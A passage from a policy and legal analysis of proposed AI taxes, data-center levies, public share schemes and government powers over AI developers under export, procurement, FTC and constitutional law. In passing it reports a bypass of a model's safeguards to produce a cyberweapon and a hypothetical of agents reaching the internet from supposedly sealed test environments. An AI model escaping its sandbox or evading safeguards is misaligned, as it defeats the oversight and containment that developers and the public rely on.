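The proposal closest to Amodei's 3 percent tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced on August 6 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Osmonbekov reports that a large AI company would owe the higher of 3 percent of its revenue or 2 percent of the value of its tokens, the small units of text and other data that models process and that business customers pay for. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

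The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. A new Work Protection Administration would run the program through grants to states, cities, unions and other groups, and citizens would not get a dividend.

In an op-ed published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar argues that a usage tax has an advantage over a profits tax because it works "even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit". Anthropic's third quarter supports this point. But the tax would raise only small amounts at first. If a public job cost $60,000 a year, a 3 percent tax on Anthropic's current revenue would pay for about 34,000 jobs. Employing one percent of the American labor force, about 1.7 million people, would cost $102 billion a year. A 3 percent tax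 would raise that much only if taxable AI revenue reached $3.4 trillion a year, so a large jobs program would need much higher rates.

Token taxes also have a measurement problem. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that AI companies define tokens differently and can change their definitions, so the same question may use more tokens in one model than in another. Casar's bill avoids much of this by taxing the tokens' value. A company that switched to larger tokens would sell fewer of them at a higher price and owe about the same. The token tax would exceed the revenue tax only if the tokens' value were more than 1.5 times the taxable revenue. This might happen at a company that gives away much of its service, depending on how officials value free use.

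Downloadable models are harder to tax because there may be no sale. Under Casar's bill, a company that runs one would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut labor costs. Tax officials could establish this fairly easily when a call center replaces its staff with chatbots. But Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer new lawyers without laying anyone off. Officials would have to estimate how many people the firm would otherwise have hired.

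Other Democrats want to tax data centers, as Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, explains:

- **Ron Wyden.** The Oregon senator's draft plan would end several tax breaks for data centers, including the immediate deduction for equipment, and tax their operators' gross receipts. He wants to give priority to people whom AI harms economically.
- **Mark Warner.** The Virginia senator's bill would also end the immediate deduction for AI data centers.
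- **Andrea Salinas.** The Oregon representative's bill would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, or about $5 per American, for purposes such as housing and public lands.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a similar energy tax and higher taxes on wealth and corporations, according to her office's *Tax AI and Invest in People* (2026).

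Electricity use is easy to measure when a utility supplies the power, and taxing it rewards efficiency. But because the tax rewards efficiency, it may miss the gains from AI. If better chips let a data center do twice as much work with the same electricity, its revenue could double while its tax stayed the same.

The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower and simpler taxes, warns that ending the equipment deduction only for data centers could drive investment abroad. Wyden's staff at the Senate Finance Committee (2026) expect construction to continue because demand for AI is strong. The Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome partly agrees with Wyden. He wrote in August that companies would build these data centers without all the subsidies, but he also thinks blocking data centers would send the business overseas.

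### How much could taxes raise?

Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, tax economists who have written about AI for Brookings and the Tax Policy Center, doubt that any tax aimed only at AI would raise much. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they argue that a tax high enough to save many jobs would shrink the sales it depends on, while a tax that raised a lot of money would probably do little to slow the use of AI.

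They see different weaknesses in each kind of tax. A tax on the computing power used in training would raise less money as training became more efficient. A token tax would add to costs across the economy, whether people used AI productively or wastefully. A tax on unusually high profits would discourage investment less, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

Ordinary taxes could raise much more if AI speeds up growth. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid growth could add up to $216 billion in federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is about $640 per American, not far below the payment from the Sanders fund, although Congress could spend the revenue on anything.

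The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers and investors kept their current shares of national income, but Iselin and Nunn expect a larger share to go to investors, who pay lower tax rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) cautions that such projections depend on guesses about wages, inequality and the cost of helping people who lose their jobs. Congress could also change the tax rates.

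In a paper, Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner consider how AI could change federal debt by 2056. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the debt will rise from 101 percent of the economy's annual output to 175 percent by then. In the paper's scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, to between about 126 and 136 percent. Gordon and Patel note that the largest reduction comes when workers lose their jobs to AI and most of the gains go to the richest people.

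This differs from the Yale result because the Yale comparison holds growth constant and changes only how workers and investors divide it. Dynan and her coauthors also vary growth, inequality and job losses, so a scenario with fewer jobs may still have more income to tax. Both studies support taxing capital more effectively. In the scenario with the largest reduction, taxing the gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below its current share of output.

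### Ordinary taxes or public shares

Opponents of special AI taxes argue that existing taxes are enough because they apply to every business that profits from AI. Investors pay capital gains tax when they sell their stock, and data centers pay property tax. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites Loudoun County, Virginia, which lowered residents' tax burden in 2025 partly because of revenue from data centers.

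Ordinary taxes also reach AI's customers, who may gain more from AI than its developers do. Suppose insurance companies pay Larkspur, the imaginary developer, $1 billion for AI that lets them cut $6 billion in wages. Their profits rise by about $5.5 billion, including the payroll tax they no longer owe, and they pay about $1.1 billion more in corporate tax. A 5 percent levy on those sales would raise only $50 million, and shares in Larkspur would give the public none of the insurers' gain.

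However, the government loses tax on the $6 billion in wages. Payroll taxes of 15.3 percent would have brought in about $900 million, and income tax at an average rate of 10 percent another $600 million. If the workers stay unemployed, the government collects about $400 million less overall, before counting any tax that the insurers' shareholders pay. If the workers soon find jobs at similar pay, it collects more overall.

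In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF expects most displaced workers to find new jobs. The Tax Foundation adds that there is no evidence so far of massive job losses. Both claims rely on experience with earlier technologies. They are good reasons not to spend as if mass unemployment were certain, but weaker reasons not to prepare a tax in case it happens.

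Supporters of public shares reply that ordinary taxes miss much of the wealth AI creates. Investors owe capital gains tax only when they sell, and if they hold a stock until they die, nobody pays income tax on its gain up to that point. Anthropic's first day of trading added about $190 billion to its owners' wealth, but they owed tax on the gain only if they sold. A 5 percent public stake would have gained about $9.5 billion.

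Brookings describes an extreme case in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of their earnings. Such companies would report little taxable profit for years. Their share prices could still rise because investors would expect larger profits later, and a public fund that held shares would gain from the increase.

The fund would still have to sell shares or collect dividends to turn that increase into cash, so Congress could instead tax the gains directly. Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax very wealthy people every year on the rise in value of their publicly traded stock, whether or not they sold it. The tax would bring in cash and would apply to gains from any industry, including those of the insurers' shareholders in the Larkspur example.

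Public shares would still reach some owners whom Wyden's tax would miss. Foreign investors generally owe no US tax when they sell shares in an American company, and neither do most pension funds and university endowments. If a company issued new shares to the public, all of these owners would own a smaller percentage of it.

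## What existing law and the Constitution allow

Under existing law, the executive branch can require a developer to fill its orders before those of other customers, restrict some exports, set terms for the models it buys and investigate misleading claims. None of these powers clearly lets it decide which models Americans may use. Congress could grant that power, and the Constitution would mostly affect the procedure for using it. Senator Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company's stock without payment would be much harder to defend in court.

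### The Defense Production Act

When Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act of 1950 in February, he was probably relying on Title I. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I contains two kinds of power. The president can make a company fill government orders first, which agencies do regularly. The president can also make a company accept a contract, or allocate goods and services on whatever conditions national defense requires. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have hardly tested it.

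How strong the government's case would be depends on what it demands:

| Demand | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Serve the government before other customers | Well established |
| Report on training and safety tests | President Biden used a separate part of the act, Title VII, for this |
| Supply the existing model without contractual limits on its use | Disputed |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | Weak |

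Hegseth seems to have wanted Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that Claude without those limits is the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude without limits to anyone, so the government would be demanding a new product, and federal regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage.

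An order to retrain a model would be much harder to defend, since a retrained model looks like a new product. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. The FBI relied on an older and vaguer law than the one the government would use against Anthropic, so the government would start from a stronger position, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something it opposes.

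Ignoring a formal order could bring criminal penalties, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency injunction. The threat alone may change a company's behavior, which is why Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to giving officials "tools to extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Libertarians have a similar complaint. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes the law as a general tool that presidents of both parties use to intervene in the economy.

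Congress has to renew the act periodically, and the extension in force during the dispute ran through September 2026. In October the administration was using the act's funding to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. But the power to compel companies is separate from the power to fund them, so a new threat against a developer would depend on Congress having renewed Title I.

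### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's June 12 order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export and takes effect immediately. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

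David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Export law covers technology as well as goods. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is about whether a company "releases" a model to someone when the model answers that person's question.

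Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position that such access is an export weak. A user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government's letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country.

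The government has two better arguments. A foreign company could use a model's answers to copy its abilities, a technique called distillation. Just Security points out that some answers, such as code for a missile guidance system, might also be controlled technology. This second argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it supports banning all foreign use only if the developer's filters don't work.

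*AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2026), a law review article, argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers commercial AI because it has both civilian and military uses. Even if that is right, Commerce would still have to show that using a model counts as exporting it. The government's case is strongest for weights that a company sends abroad. The November chip rule also targets remote access, but mainly by requiring licenses to export the chips themselves, which export law clearly covers.

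Anthropic restored Fable on July 1 after agreeing to send some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, had already sued over the order, arguing that it "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", as War on the Rocks reported. Such cases are hard to bring because Congress exempted export decisions from the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. A company can still argue that an order went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

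### Conditions on federal purchases

The government has wide freedom to choose its suppliers and contract terms, so the Pentagon can insist on an "any lawful use" term when it buys a model. It has less power to exclude a supplier from other companies' work, because that power depends on the supply-chain laws at issue in Anthropic's two lawsuits.

A president who wanted to go further could order every federal contractor that develops AI to hire a safety auditor, under a 1949 law that lets the president set policy to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. When Biden used that law to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether he had the authority. The audit requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only the models the government buys, since a buyer has an interest in whether a product is safe. Extending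 it to everything else the company develops would raise the same doubts as the vaccine rule.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic without an AI-specific law because its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices covers most industries. Walker (2026) reported on September 30 that the FTC was investigating both companies, in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. By mid-October, the agency had sent them subpoenas over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

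Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them. That day Anthropic was presenting its stock offering to investors. It had warned them to expect the government to scrutinize it more than its competitors. It also said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models.

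Each document demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators could use these records to check whether a company's public statements matched what its staff knew. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, advertised that it tested its agents in sealed environments, while internal messages showed that the agents had been reaching the internet for weeks. The FTC could call that advertisement deceptive.

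Unfairness does not require a false statement. The FTC has to show that a practice:

1. causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. causes injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid;
3. does more harm than good for consumers and competition.

The second point is easy to show for the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. On the third, OpenAI could argue that hacking tests reveal dangers before release, and the FTC could reply that a better-sealed test would have revealed the same dangers. The first point is the hardest to show. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but Hugging Face is a technology company, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

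Courts have defined the limits of the FTC's power in cases about data security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel company Wyndham for leaving guests' payment details open to hackers. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required "reasonable" security without saying what the company had to do. An order requiring a developer to make its models reasonably safe could fail for the same reason.

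The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It normally negotiates an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. An order can also require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos after the FTC accused it of deceiving users.

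For now the FTC is requesting evidence through subpoenas and demands for testimony, and it must go to court if a company refuses. The investigation could expose false safety claims, but the FTC can't use it to require approval of every new model.

### Would taking shares require compensation?

Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. If the transfer in the Sanders bill were a taking, the government would owe the owners roughly what the shares were worth, or $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate.

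The leading case on personal property is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support the price of raisins, federal officials had required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next. Growers kept a claim to any profit left after the government disposed of the raisins. The Horne family refused, and the government demanded about $680,000 from them. The Supreme Court ruled that taking raisins requires compensation just as taking land does, and that the growers' claim to leftover profit did not change this.

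Shares are also personal property. Law professor Ilya Somin's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) argues that seizing half a company's stock is an obvious taking, whatever Sanders calls it, because otherwise the government could take a house and call it a tax payable in land. Somin wrote before Sanders introduced the bill, which charges an excise tax payable in newly issued shares, and that design gives supporters two replies.

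Supporters of the Sanders fund first argue that existing owners would keep every share they have. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *Sharing the Algorithm* that issuing new shares dilutes the value of the old ones but does not confiscate them. Courts are more lenient toward measures that only reduce what property is worth, and the Supreme Court has upheld zoning rules that cut the value of land by 75 percent. But the Sanders fund would gain votes, board seats and dividends, while a zoning board gains no ownership of the land it regulates. That makes the share transfer look more like the one in *Horne*.

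The other reply is that taxes are not takings. Courts have long accepted this for ordinary taxes, including heavy ones. Americans sometimes pay taxes in things other than money, and Bearer-Friend's *Tax Without Cash* gives examples such as a used flatbed truck and a few hours a month answering phones at city hall. The main precedent is *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tenth of the empty shells from oyster packers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a tax paid in stock "readily fits" this case.

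*Horne* makes that less certain. The government cited the oyster case there too, and the Court answered that Maryland had already owned the oysters. A court could distinguish Anthropic's case the same way, since no one claims that the government already owns the company.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that the biggest obstacle is a test of whether an asset is fungible, that is, whether one unit is as good as another, as with cash. Under this test, a general duty to pay money is a tax, while a demand for one specific thing is a taking. No court has decided how the test applies to publicly traded stock. Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq and so have a public market price, but an AI division that a larger company had just split off under the bill would have no market price at first.

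Congress could reduce the risk by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in stock. If Larkspur owed $50 billion, it could pay in cash, borrow the money or hand over shares worth that much. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may take property to cover a tax debt, so long as it doesn't keep more than the taxpayer owes. But a company that paid in cash would keep the government off its board, so this version would work better for people who want revenue than for those who want control.

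A tax that survived this challenge could still violate the constitutional rule that Congress must divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. If that rule applied to a $7 trillion tax, taxpayers in Mississippi would owe about $60 billion, although the state has no leading AI developer. Sanders calls his tax an excise, which is exempt from the rule, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that it works economically like a property tax. Senator Wyden's tax on unsold stock gains faces a related question, which the Supreme Court left open in *Moore v. United States* (2024).

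The government can control a company without taking half of it. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) favors a "golden share", a special share that would let the government overrule certain company decisions. He also suggests treating AI companies like public utilities. The utility approach has a firmer legal basis, because courts have allowed governments to regulate utilities' prices for more than a century, provided investors can earn a fair return.

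A developer would probably have a weaker claim to compensation if the government only blocked its model. In 1887 the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas could ban alcohol without compensating a brewer, because the state was preventing harm and took nothing for itself. However, *TakeTok*, a law review comment on the TikTok ban, finds little case law on whether the government owes compensation for national security bans or forced sales.

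### Free speech and models

In the 1990s, EFF, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption and helped establish that computer code can be speech. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns. The comparison is closest when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since researchers can study and modify it. But programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

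Even if model weights are speech, the government could probably restrict a dangerous model because of what it does. In 2001 a federal appeals court stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the ban because it targeted what the program could do. In 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because of the danger to Americans' data.

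Free speech law would matter most to Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release. Courts distrust rules that make speakers get permission first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system and required censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to ban a film. If judges treated downloadable models like films, the regulator, not the developer, would have to sue when it refused to approve a release.

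The claim is weaker for a chatbot that runs on the company's servers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to rule that a chatbot's answers are speech, though a higher court could disagree.

The First Amendment may not protect a developer's refusal to allow a particular use of its model. Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon was clearly protected speech, but the two courts in its case disagreed about whether the government had punished the criticism or the refusal to sell. The Supreme Court has protected some refusals and not others. In 2006 it ruled that Congress could make law schools give military recruiters equal access, because hosting a recruiter is mostly conduct. In 2023 it ruled that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because each site would express a message.

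By that reasoning, an order to supply the existing Claude without contractual limits looks more like a requirement to host a recruiter. Forced retraining would be closer to the web designer's case if choosing how a model responds counts as an editorial decision. The Supreme Court gave that view some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by treating some social media feeds as expression. However, several justices questioned how far that idea extends to algorithms.

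### When the government attaches a condition

The government often offers a company a benefit the company has no right to, such as a contract, in return for something the government could not simply take. Courts limit these bargains through the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions.

The leading case on speech conditions is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress may decide what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what an American group says outside the program. The Pentagon can therefore require "any lawful use" of a model it buys, since that term defines what it is buying. It could not make a contract conditional on Anthropic publicly endorsing autonomous weapons or ceasing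 to criticize them.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) limits the conditions officials can attach to a land-use permit. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida. Officials told him to build on only one acre or pay to restore public wetlands miles away, and they denied the permit when he refused. The Supreme Court ruled that such a demand must be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportionate to it, even if officials ask only for money.

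Suppose a regulator would approve Larkspur's new model only if the company gave 5 percent of its stock to a public fund. The stock would have no connection to the danger that the model might help hackers, while a demand that Larkspur improve its safeguards or pay to monitor attacks would. However, the Supreme Court has applied the *Koontz* test, which requires such a connection, only to land-use permits, and it has said that the test does not apply to taxes.

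Pesticide law may be a better guide to licensing. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the government require companies to submit safety data, including trade secrets, as a condition of selling a pesticide. In *Horne*, it refused to treat selling raisins as a comparable privilege, noting that pesticides are dangerous. A frontier model with serious hacking abilities is more like a pesticide in this respect, so a license that required developers to share test results would probably be valid. That reasoning doesn't extend to requiring developers to hand over shares, because holding shares doesn't help the regulator judge whether a model is safe.

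The government would not have to compensate OpenAI for its reported gift of stock if the gift were truly voluntary. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* (2025) argues that the Takings Clause should also prevent companies from trading ownership stakes for favorable policies. Somin also objects on legal grounds to stakes obtained through pressure, but thinks they are less clearly unconstitutional than Sanders's plan.

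In practice, a company that has agreed to a deal rarely sues over it, and its shareholders may not be able to. After the AIG rescue, a shareholder sued because the government's stake had diluted the existing shares. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to pursue it.

### Why a licensing system needs Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of vast economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using a rarely invoked part of the Clean Air Act to move power companies away from coal. Rozenshtein notes that the Court applied it again to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

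Deciding which AI models Americans may use would very likely count as a major question. No statute lets CAISI block a release. The law that gives the FTC broad authority over unfair practices does not mention licensing, and Trump's June order on testing rules out a mandatory license. The export law provides for licenses, but Commerce would have to read the word "export" very broadly to cover domestic use of a model. Since 2024, courts have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves, without deferring to the agency.

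The government could answer that Congress deliberately wrote the Defense Production Act and the export law in broad terms, and that judges usually defer more to presidents on national security. This argument is strongest for a short emergency measure against one model and much less convincing for a permanent system that covers every developer.

A new statute such as the MONITOR Act would largely solve the major questions problem, because the doctrine concerns only whether Congress granted the power. Congress would also have to give the regulator a standard to follow, though the Supreme Court has accepted very general ones and has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. The power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow would be extraordinary, but the draft SAFE AI Act names it explicitly, so CAISI would not have to infer it from a general instruction to keep AI safe.
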